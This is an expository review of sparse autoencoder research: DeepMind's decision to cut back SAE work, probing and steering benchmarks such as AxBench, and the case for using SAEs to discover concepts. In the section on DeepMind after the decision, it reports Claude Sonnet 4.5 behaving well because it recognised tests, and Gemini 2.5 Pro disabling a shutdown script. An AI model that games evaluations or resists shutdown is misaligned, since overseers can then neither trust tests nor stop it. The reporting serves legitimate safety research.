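The researchers are also unsure whether they needed an SAE for this. They doubt at one point in the post that they would ever have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, short of reading through the data. But they also think they could plausibly have found it with more time, because Kantamneni and colleagues had matched their own SAE discoveries with simple baselines. They add that since the flaw was in the data, the SAE need not belong to the model that the probe will monitor. A team could check a dataset with a small open model that already has SAEs, then train its probe on a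 larger model that has none.

### Why the sparse probes transferred worse

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations and guess that several are at work.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not let a sparse probe detect it reliably. This is the explanation that would count against SAEs in general, because people want to detect concepts like harmful intent, and SAEs would be of limited use if they could not isolate such concepts even when working as designed. A milder explanation is that "harmful" is a fuzzy category that depends on the labelers' values, though that would make it odd that a linear probe trained on one set of sources did almost perfectly on another.

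In two of the other explanations, the problem is the quality of current SAEs. The dictionary may contain the right concepts only in a distorted form, or it may lack some of them, so the probe has to approximate the missing directions with the latents it has. Better training could in principle fix either problem.

The last explanation is that a dictionary represents misleading patterns just as well as meaningful ones, so restricting a probe to a few latents doesn't steer it toward the meaningful ones. The question-mark latent is an example. A person could remove the misleading latents, but the team had in effect already done this when it cleaned the data, which helped both kinds of probe.

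Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment is weaker evidence about SAEs than the post implied. Like the reader who commented on the 113-dataset study, he argued that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes an advantage. He thought the experiment instead tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and that the failure of this claim is a problem for interpretability as a whole. He would consider the experiment a fair test of SAEs if people used their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the classifier may use.

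In the same exchange, which Marks copied from X into the comments, Nanda replied that he would have been happy with an SAE probe slightly worse than the linear probe. He took a large gap as a sign that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE is bad.

Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse probes but doesn't apply to the reconstructions. A linear probe on a reconstruction can use every coordinate, so the limit on the number of latents can't explain why the probe did worse. The fault is in the SAE, which either discarded information that matters on unfamiliar prompts or kept the misleading patterns better than the meaningful ones.

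A reader of the post by Smith and colleagues raised another possibility, that the SAE might have found one of the model's own concepts, which overlaps almost entirely with the benchmark's idea of harmful intent. A probe built on that concept would lose points on the benchmark even though it described the model correctly. The reader suggested testing whether the probes can predict the model's refusals, which would measure how accurately they describe the model instead of how well they match human labels.

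### What the team cut back, and why

The team deprioritised "fundamental SAE research" (work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves) "for the moment", but kept SAEs as a tool. Smith and colleagues said they were not committing to giving up on SAEs and did not think everyone else should stop, but they thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

They also write that their probing results alone would not have justified the change. Marks's copy of the exchange has Nanda's own list of reasons, and the post has a similar one:

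- SAEs had lost to baselines on several practical tasks. Besides the two probing studies, the post cites work on unlearning (removing a model's knowledge of a subject), on steering, and on detecting deception, where Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found linear probes ahead.
- Dictionaries had known defects. Some concepts were missing, some latents stayed silent on text that should have activated them, and some general latents lost cases to more specific ones, a fault called feature absorption.
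- The few successes against proper baselines mostly involved narrow tasks with simple concepts, such as recognising regular expressions (patterns for searching text), or came from exploration.

The team based its argument more on the pattern of results than on any one result. It reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, tasks where they outperform other methods should not be so hard to find. Nanda mentioned that his colleagues disagreed about how much weight the harmful-intent study deserved. He thought most of the good applications were in generating hypotheses and discovery, and he leaned towards keeping that work at the centre of the field.

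Smith and colleagues recommended that anyone continuing with SAEs work less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and more on identifying what limits SAEs in practice. They wanted researchers to take a known defect, work out its cause, change the training, and check that the defect had shrunk. Their example was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size to keep broad concepts alongside narrow ones. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with less compute, or for other clustering methods with similar benefits. A slightly worse dictionary that takes much less compute to train may be worthwhile if nobody expects it to hold the model's true concepts.

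The team was most excited about using sparse autoencoders for exploratory debugging, which means investigating strange behaviour that nobody can explain. For its own work, the team planned to compare versions of a model to find out what training had changed, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before they answer.

### Google DeepMind after the decision

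Nine months later, the team described a broader change of course in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). It gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal and would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It would judge its progress on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. Google DeepMind adds in a companion post that research can have a large impact without near-complete understanding of a model.

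In the statement, the team describes its SAE work as a cautionary tale. During much of 2024, the researchers had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. They could tell which designs had lower error, but not what the SAEs could be used for. They say they learned far more from tasks such as out-of-distribution probing, and could not have reached their decision with any confidence without them. Subhash and Josh had similarly warned, based on the 113 datasets, that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

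By December the team held that SAEs are powerful for unsupervised discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it. A footnote cites a counterexample from Nguyen and colleagues, who found SAEs better for classifiers that detect personal information, though even there SAEs did worse when all the data was in English.

Google DeepMind's main illustration comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The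 DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. The team also notes that the direction might contain some concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused some of the misaligned behaviour rather than revealed it, but thinks this is unlikely.

A second case concerns debugging mysterious behaviour, which the March post had described as the most promising use of SAEs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through maths problems in a computer terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The team began with the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning. This suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that the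 shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They stopped there, without needing an SAE. So a baseline can be hard to beat in debugging too, at least while models write out their reasoning in a form people can follow.

In the same month, the team released Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues believe is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. They stored about 110 petabytes of data for it and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* offers the tools to the wider community but repeats that fundamental research on SAEs remains a low priority. In their technical paper, McDougall and colleagues attribute the release to a surge of work by researchers who use SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour. The team could support this work with a known tool without giving higher priority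 to inventing a better one.

McDougall and colleagues also applied several of the March findings in the release. They made the SAEs for chat models by fine-tuning existing SAEs on the models' own replies. They also used Matryoshka training and added a penalty, adapted from the team's earlier work, against latents that activate on a large share of tokens and are often hard to interpret. Much of the release goes beyond ordinary SAEs, including transcoders, which imitate the computation of part of the network instead of copying its activations, so that researchers can trace how latents in one layer influence latents in another.

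### Whether other teams followed

Anthropic continued this line of work in 2025. Its researchers developed cross-layer transcoders, which extend the transcoder across many layers, and McDougall and colleagues cite that work as a reason for including such models in Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind describes Lindsey's group as using a mixture of learned features, probes and steering to investigate odd behaviour late in the year. This is evidence of the group's practice, not of a stated policy. The mixture fits the Sonnet 4.5 case, where Anthropic had dictionaries available but used a simpler method because it worked better.

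Researchers took different lessons from the results. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed. He had never counted on one, and already thought of SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering, loosely linked to the model's mechanisms. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly. He found the cross-layer transcoders exciting but still thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the effort the field had put into them. Subhash and Josh called SAEs an exciting technique with little evidence so far of usefulness in their current form. They had wanted SAEs to win, but said promising results disappeared each time they found a stronger baseline.

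Academic research on SAEs continued into 2026, much of it on the limitations that Smith and colleagues had asked people to study. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML that year, started from the growing number of negative results on practical tasks and examined whether SAEs recover meaningful concepts at all.

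## Steering and concept detection on AxBench

People also want to use latents for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested SAEs for both detection and steering on the same concepts, two months before Google DeepMind's post on harmful intent. They compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several simple ways of finding a direction in activation space.

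The concepts in AxBench are labels of SAE latents. Wu and colleagues used four SAEs, covering layers 10 and 20 of the chat-tuned Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of the chat-tuned Gemma-2-9B. For each SAE, they sampled 500 automatic labels from Neuronpedia, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". This should favour SAEs, because every concept already has a latent with that label.

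GPT-4o-mini then wrote 72 training texts for each concept by answering ordinary instructions with text that included the concept. The 72 negative examples were Gemma's normal answers to other instructions. The test set of about 72 texts also had hard negatives, which use a related word in an unrelated sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

### Amplifying one latent

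One of the concepts is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", the label of a latent at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The label identifies the latent, so nobody has to search for it. To steer with it, Wu and colleagues add its direction to the activation at every token:

$$x' = x + s\,m\,w$$

Here $w$ is the latent's unit-length direction, $m$ is the highest strength Neuronpedia lists for the latent, and $s$ is the steering factor. If $m$ were 50, a factor of 4 would add $200w$.

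When asked to explain natural selection with $s = 4$, the model answered "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and then described evolution as an event with enthusiastic attendees.

GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept ($c$), whether it relates to the instruction ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

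The answer about natural selection got 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2. When the researchers prompted the model to sound positive instead, its answer compared nature to a sculptor and got 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors on ten instructions per concept. They used five instructions to choose the factor and the other five to measure the result.

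### Scores for detection and steering

These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model rates the text, or writes a prompt that asks for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns an edit to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
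| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Average positive activation minus average negative activation | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | The latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | The latent that best detects the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | A classifier on raw activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | A classifier that ignores the model | 0.914 | not applicable |

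Full fine-tuning scored 0.676 for steering, but the researchers could afford to test it only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts.

The difference of means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied for best at concept detection. Adding 3,600 negative examples, which left only about 1% of texts positive, barely changed the ranking, even though sparse latents might seem well suited to rare concepts.

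Steering with SAEs usually failed outright. Their best average overall score at any layer was 0.191. The lowest overall score above zero is 1, so at most about one answer in five scored above zero on all three criteria. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAEs stayed below 0.2 on both.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the SAE. A direction can detect a concept without producing it when added to an activation. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation, while unrelated noise $n$ shifts both coordinates equally. The activation is $(1+n,\,n)$ with the concept and $(n,\,n)$ without it. A probe with weights $(1,-1)$ cancels the noise and detects the concept perfectly, but adding $(1,-1)$ to an activation also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't change. If the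 noise has the same average in both groups, the difference of means is $(1,0)$, the same change the concept makes.

The supervised methods are also cheap. Wu and colleagues put the cost of ReFT-r1 at about $0.008 per concept, and they released dictionaries of about 16,000 supervised directions as replacements for SAEs. At that rate, each dictionary would cost about $130. But they took the concepts from SAE labels, and they acknowledge that supervised methods need someone to name the concepts in advance.

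### Why the SAEs lost

An SAE could do badly on AxBench because its dictionary has no latent for the concept, because the researchers chose the wrong latent based on a wrong label, or because the latent detects the concept without causing the model to express it.

SAE-A helps to separate these causes by ignoring the labels and using the training texts to find the latent with the highest AUROC. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 and closed 90% of the gap to the difference of means, so most of the detection loss came from the labels rather than from missing latents. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' results, since Neuronpedia's labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. But word counts alone scored 0.914, so many of SAE-A's chosen latents may respond to a typical word instead of the concept.

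Choosing latents that were better detectors did not improve steering, and SAE-A scored slightly lower than the original latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a similar problem on three other tasks. Steering with more of the latents that ranked highest by statistical measures did not reliably help, and beyond some point adding more made the results worse.

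This suggests that some latents detect a concept without causing the model to express it. It could also mean that the dictionary has no latent that can cause the model to express the concept, and Wu and colleagues did not search for the latent that steers best. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) objects that AxBench assumes a fixed list of concepts, while each unsupervised method finds its own. The objection is weaker for these SAEs, because the list came from their labels, but it still applies wherever a label describes something the latent doesn't represent.

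### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that many of the latents AxBench tested were unsuited to steering. The paper distinguishes input features, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular tokens.

To tell them apart, they first use the logit lens, a technique that converts a latent's direction into a list of the 20 tokens it most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the token on the list that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score is the change in

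$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

between the normal run and the amplified one.

A latent at layer 8 of the model responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school" instead of "primary", as if predicting the word after "primary". A latent at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and amplifying it too much made the model repeat "hair".

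In a random sample of 100 latents per layer from the two Gemma-2 models, input features were common in the first half of the network and output features in the last third. Few latents scored high on both. A person who reads the texts that activate the "primary" latent would label it correctly but be unable to steer with it.

When Arad and colleagues kept only the AxBench concepts whose latent had an output score of at least 0.1, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. This supports the idea that latents with little effect on the output had lowered the average.

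Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but that compares their filtered scores with Wu and colleagues' SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Relative to their own unfiltered scores, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why their unfiltered scores were higher than Wu and colleagues' scores. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, and did not rescore the competing methods.

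Arad and colleagues also averaged each rating over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results. Suppose one answer is rated 2, 0 and 2, and another 0, 2 and 2. Under AxBench's method, both answers score zero, so the overall score is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2. Because averaging the ratings first never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one, the new SAE scores are not directly comparable with the old scores for LoRA or ReFT-r1.

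The filter also drops concepts rather than finding better latents for them, so the filtered average covers only the concepts that remain, while the published scores for other methods cover all 500. It doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a dropped concept. When *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) excluded concepts with low fluency or relevance ratings, one method's apparent improvement over the unsteered model rose from 96% to 119%, only because the concepts that method handled badly had been removed.

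*From Input to Output* (2026) therefore plots the steering score against the share of concepts kept, using Gemma-2-2B. The paper's own filter has a language model judge each latent's inputs and effects. The area under its curve was 30.5% larger than with the output-score filter and 23.2% larger than with no filter. These figures imply that the area was about 6% smaller with the output-score filter than with no filter.

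### Choosing concepts that fit the latents

Arad and colleagues' filter needs no labelled examples of the concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use thousands. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that predict the tags.

For each latent–tag pair, they predicted that a post had the tag whenever the share of its tokens on which the latent was active passed a threshold. They scored each pair with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs from each forum.

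The selected latents often steered well. In one example, the researchers amplified the "alcohol" latent and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then added a warning about excessive drinking, which earned an overall score of 1.5. On several forums, the average was close to the LoRA score published by Wu and colleagues. On the concept rating alone, the selected latents nearly matched prompting.

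The steering procedure also differed, setting the latent to a fixed strength instead of adding a multiple of its direction. This probably doesn't explain the gain, because steering with 100 random latents under their Neuronpedia labels gave results that largely agreed with the original benchmark.

Both the labels and the choice of latents seem to have mattered. The selected latents steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia labels, so the improvement did not come only from clearer descriptions. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, who had expected that a latent could correlate with a topic without affecting the output. The difference may have been small because their measure gives higher scores to latents that stay active throughout a text about baseball. SAE-A scores a latent by its highest strength anywhere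 in the text, so a latent that responds to a single word can score highly.

The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs. Wu and colleagues scored LoRA on 500 concepts fixed in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the concepts it represents best. Jørgensen and Hansen's tags are also simpler than Neuronpedia's labels, and prompting scored higher on them too. LoRA might have as well, but they did not test it on the new concepts. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its SAEs.

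The published LoRA score was itself low. Wu and colleagues reported about 0.64 for Gemma-2-2B. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the 500 concepts with the same model, after trying four learning rates for each concept.

### How much of the finding survives

SAE steering did not beat prompting in either reply. Arad and colleagues' best score was 0.546, compared with 1.075 for prompting at the same layer in the original study. Jørgensen and Hansen ran prompting on their own labels and still found it ahead overall, despite claiming in their title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They argue that prompting is an unfair standard because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and they call steering a form of controlled damage that is of limited use in a product. They think it is useful in research for checking whether a latent's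 label describes what the latent does.

Methods that change activations can outperform prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained interventions to imitate a prompt's effect, and they beat prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma models, although the smaller model's answers became less relevant to the question. A general weakness of activation steering therefore can't explain SAEs' low scores.

The replies show that the original averages understated what some latents can do. A researcher who is free to choose the concept can find latents in a dictionary that steer about as well as the weaker fine-tuning methods. But AxBench and the probing studies fix the concept beforehand, and nobody in this exchange has shown SAEs matching prompting or well-tuned fine-tuning under that condition.

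SAEs also did worse than an existing method at unlearning. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They could suppress correct answers by intervening on biology-related latents, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing fine-tuning method. The SAE version did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects, though it seemed to disturb the model's predictions on ordinary web text less. Simply switching off a latent that clearly responded to biology had no noticeable effect. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is more favourable to the approach.

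## The argument for discovering unknown concepts

In the probing, steering and unlearning studies, researchers chose a concept and then measured how well an SAE could detect, add or remove it. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are better at finding concepts that nobody has specified than at these tasks. They claim that this distinction "cleanly separates" the negative results from the positive ones. The paper appeared in June 2025, three months after Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research, and became an ICML position paper in 2026.

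### The four premises

1. Where SAEs lost to baselines, the concept was an input to the task. The researchers asked, for example, whether a name belonged to a basketball player.
2. In discovery, the concept is the output. A researcher might have a set of news headlines with engagement figures and ask which concepts predict engagement.
3. An SAE supplies a set of candidate concepts that is "both tractable and expressive". A computer can search all of it, and the entries are varied and precise enough to include useful answers.
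4. Researchers can check a proposed concept without relying on the SAE. They can have people or a language model mark the headlines that contain it, then measure whether those headlines got more engagement.

The position paper's main evidence comes from HypotheSAEs, a method for finding concepts in text that predict an outcome, and from Anthropic's work on how a language model plans rhymes and adds numbers. The same five people wrote the HypotheSAEs paper and the position paper, so HypotheSAEs is not independent support. Anthropic used transcoders, which Peng and colleagues count as a kind of SAE.

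The rhyme example shows why a latent's precision matters. A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line of verse ending in that word. If the latent had responded to every animal, its activity would not have shown that the model had already picked its rhyme.

The paper attributes the negative results partly to the information that an SAE loses and partly to the training that makes chat models good at following prompts. It also offers a more general explanation, which is that people have many good ways to act on a concept they can already name, but fewer ways to list candidate concepts.

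### What counts as unknown

Peng and colleagues call a concept known if the task specifies it beforehand, and unknown if the task is to find it. By this definition, "rabbit" was an unknown concept in the rhyme study, even though it is a familiar one. The definition covers three quite different situations.

In the rhyme study, the researchers already knew the concept "rabbit" but didn't know it was relevant. They could have quickly trained a probe for it, but they had no reason to choose that word over thousands of others.

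Some concepts are easy to describe once people see them, but nobody thinks of them beforehand. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison of two versions of the OLMo 2 language model, in which an SAE-based method showed that the larger version was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Few people would put that on a list of differences to test, but it's hard to prove that nobody would have unless experts write down their guesses before they see the SAE's output.

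Most ambitiously, SAEs might find concepts that people have no name for. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) looked for such concepts in MusicGen, a model that generates music. They trained SAEs on its activations for about 160,000 clips, most around ten seconds long. Many latents matched familiar categories such as genres and instruments, but others seemed to correspond to coherent patterns "lacking clear counterparts in theory or language".

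Singh and colleagues used a language model that accepts audio to describe each latent from the ten clips that activated it most strongly, and used audio classifiers to suggest further labels. Volunteers then listened to three clips and chose the label that best described what the clips had in common. If no label fits, the latent may represent something musicians have never named, or it may respond to several unrelated things, and it is hard to tell which. A better test for this case would ask, without using labels, whether listeners who have heard a few examples can pick out new clips that activate the latent.

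The position paper's evidence covers familiar concepts whose relevance was unknown and, to some extent, concepts that nobody had considered, but not unnamed concepts. Peng and colleagues define a concept in practice as a description in ordinary language, so their method can't output a pattern that nobody can describe.

### A poor detector that makes a good suggestion

Suppose a company has 1,000 chatbot answers and doesn't know why 150 of them drew complaints. Unknown to the company, 100 of the answers told the customer to phone a helpline. Of those 100, 60 drew complaints, compared with 90 of the other 900.

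The company runs the answers through an SAE. One latent responds to helplines, but not reliably. It activates on 80 of the 100 helpline answers and on 20 others. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the complaints, the results look like this:

| Answers | Number | Complaints | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Latent inactive | 900 | 100 | 11% |
| Helpline mentioned | 100 | 60 | 60% |
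| Helpline not mentioned | 900 | 90 | 10% |

The latent misses a fifth of the helpline answers, so it is a poor detector. But the gap between 50% and 11% is easily large enough to put it near the top of a list of candidates. Somebody reads the texts that activate it, guesses that it responds to helplines, and labels all 1,000 answers by hand, which gives the true rates of 60% and 10%. The company can then train a linear probe on these labels to monitor future answers, so the SAE's errors no longer matter.

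Peng and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that an unreliable latent directly harms detection and steering, but that in discovery a later check can catch its mistakes.

They describe discovery as the "comparative advantage" of SAEs. In economics, the term explains why it can make sense to give a job to someone who is worse at every job. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour of typing would take an hour away from surgery. But using a method of analysis for one task rarely prevents using it for another. If a language model can read the complaints and suggest helplines just as quickly, the company can use the language model for suggestions and the linear probe for detection, and it doesn't need an SAE. So even if SAEs are better at suggesting concepts than at detecting them, they are worth using only if their suggestions are better or cheaper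 than those of other methods, or include things that other methods miss.

### A division drawn after the results

Peng and colleagues proposed their division after most of the results they discuss were known. Its fit with those results is therefore weak evidence for it, because in hindsight people can usually find some line that separates successes from failures.

The idea that SAEs are for discovery is older, however. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) contrasted linear probing, which needs labelled concepts, with SAEs, which discover concepts without supervision. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind named hypothesis generation and the debugging of mysterious behaviour as promising uses for SAEs. In May, Singh and colleagues wrote that probing tests whether a model encodes a concept people already know, while their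 method looks for the concepts it encodes.

Researchers had long expected SAEs to help with discovery, but they had not expected them to be the wrong tool for known concepts. Both probing teams had looked for an SAE advantage on known concepts, and the advice against using SAEs there came from their failure to find one.

The division is also less clear than the position paper suggests, because one experiment can fall on both sides of it. One of the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used was to tell whether a headline dated from Barack Obama's presidency. A single latent that activated on strings of numbers did this with an AUROC of 0.782. It is a mediocre detector, but it is also a lead, which nobody had specified, on how headlines from those years differ from others. The mislabelled grammar sentences and the telltale full stops were also discoveries of this kind, made during a study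 of known concepts.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make SAEs more competitive on known concepts, and cite Arad and colleagues' work on selecting latents for steering. That would weaken their advice against using SAEs on known concepts, but not the case for discovery. Jørgensen and Hansen's later steering results fit this division between known and unknown concepts in one respect, since their latents did well when the researchers chose the concepts to test from the dictionary.

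### Known concepts without labelled examples

Marks, the Anthropic researcher who objected to the harmful-intent experiment, attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He thinks a larger share comes from cases where people can name the concept but have no data that isolates it.

His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and uses their gender as a cue. Suppose that in the training data every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. No labelled example separates gender from profession, so the data can't show which of the two a probe trained on it has learned. But a person who knows about the problem can look through the SAE's latents, remove those that respond to gender, and leave the rest of the classifier in place. Marks doubts that the SAE is needed to discover the gender cue,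 but he was impressed that it could help remove the cue without labels for gender.

This is a known concept in the position paper's sense, but the usual baseline isn't available. In the studies where SAEs lost, the researchers could both name the concept and get labelled examples of it, so we can't tell from those studies which of these conditions favoured the baselines. It is uncertain how much the distinction matters in practice. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words works well on the biographies, which makes the task easier than he had thought. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often, since a team willing to put serious effort into interpretability could put that effort into collecting better data instead.

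### The strength of the competition

Another possible explanation for the results is that SAEs look good at discovery because the competing methods are weak. Logistic regression and prompting are strong methods that people have refined for years, but both need a known concept. Methods for open-ended discovery are less developed, and SAEs could lose their advantage as those methods improve. Subhash and Josh saw this happen repeatedly in their own probing work.

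Peng and colleagues did compare HypotheSAEs with baselines: topic models, short word sequences, a language model asked for hypotheses, and a version that skipped the SAE and selected coordinates of the text representation directly. The SAE version produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than any of these, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. This is evidence of an advantage, but it doesn't show how SAEs compare with stronger language-model methods.

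*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger baseline. Model diffing means looking for systematic differences between two models without deciding beforehand what to look for. The researchers gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the SAE method, a separate "reader" model with an SAE processed the answers, and the latents whose frequency differed most between the two models' answers became hypotheses. In the baseline, a language model described the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar descriptions, and the language model summarised each group.

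They tried this on three pairs of models and had a language model check the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and interesting, and applied about equally often. But the methods found different things. When one of the models had extra training on risky financial advice, only the baseline detected that its answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the baseline reported that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw those tables. The SAE method also detected an increase in mathematical notation, which the baseline detected only indirectly.

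*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced the SAE method that Kempf and colleagues adapted, is more favourable to SAEs. The SAE's hypotheses held up more often than those of the language-model baselines in its three comparisons of several models at once, but the methods did about equally well in its three comparisons of two models. The paper suggests that language models lose information when they summarise or group many differences, which would matter more as the number of models grows.

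Both studies contradict a simple version of the position paper's claim, that SAEs do better whenever the target is unknown. They are consistent with a narrower claim that SAEs help most with fine details and with comparisons too large for a language model to summarise well. A participant in the exchange with Marks had raised the same doubt in 2025. He compared SAEs to clustering methods, which are useful for a first look at data but inconsistent. He thought it unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's activations nor expensive training beforehand.

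### Choosing from the list

Discovery also requires a way to choose which latents to examine. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) sets out the steps in HypotheSAEs. The SAE, which needs no labels, turns each document into a list of latent strengths. A statistical model then uses labels for an outcome $y$ to select the latents that best predict it, and a language model describes the selected latents.

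These labels are often easy to get. The website has already recorded how many people engaged with each headline, so nobody has to mark which headlines mention protests. In model diffing, the label is which model wrote the answer. In the rhyme study, the researchers needed no outcome because they looked only at latents active at one point in one text. But someone always has to supply a question that narrows the list. One use Peng and colleagues propose is finding symptoms that predict a clinical outcome. An SAE trained on medical records could help with this only if somebody has recorded the outcome.

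Without such a question, the list is hard to search. Singh and colleagues calculated that if just 1% of the 65,536 latents in one of their larger dictionaries were active, listening to ten clips for each would take about 18 hours, not counting the time needed to work out what the clips had in common. Automatic labelling is faster, but it can give a useful latent a dull or wrong description, which may lead researchers to overlook it.

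Searching a large dictionary also produces false leads. If 10,000 latents have no connection with the outcome and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, about 500 will. Testing the selected concepts on new data removes most of these, but not concepts that predict the outcome only because they accompany something the researcher already knows about. In the complaints example, a latent for apologies might predict complaints only because the chatbot apologises whenever it sends someone to the helpline. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* therefore lets researchers name variables they already know about, so that the selection can take them into account.

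### Concepts that never make the list

Checking a proposal can show that it is wrong, but it can't reveal a concept the SAE missed. Suppose the chatbot's faint sarcasm also annoyed customers, but no latent represented sarcasm. The helpline hypothesis would still pass every check, and the company might stop looking before it found the sarcasm.

The information that an SAE discards is therefore a problem for discovery as well as detection, and it is harder to notice in discovery. Researchers can measure how much an SAE has lost about a known concept by comparing it with a linear probe trained on the raw activations, but they cannot train that probe for a concept they have not yet identified.

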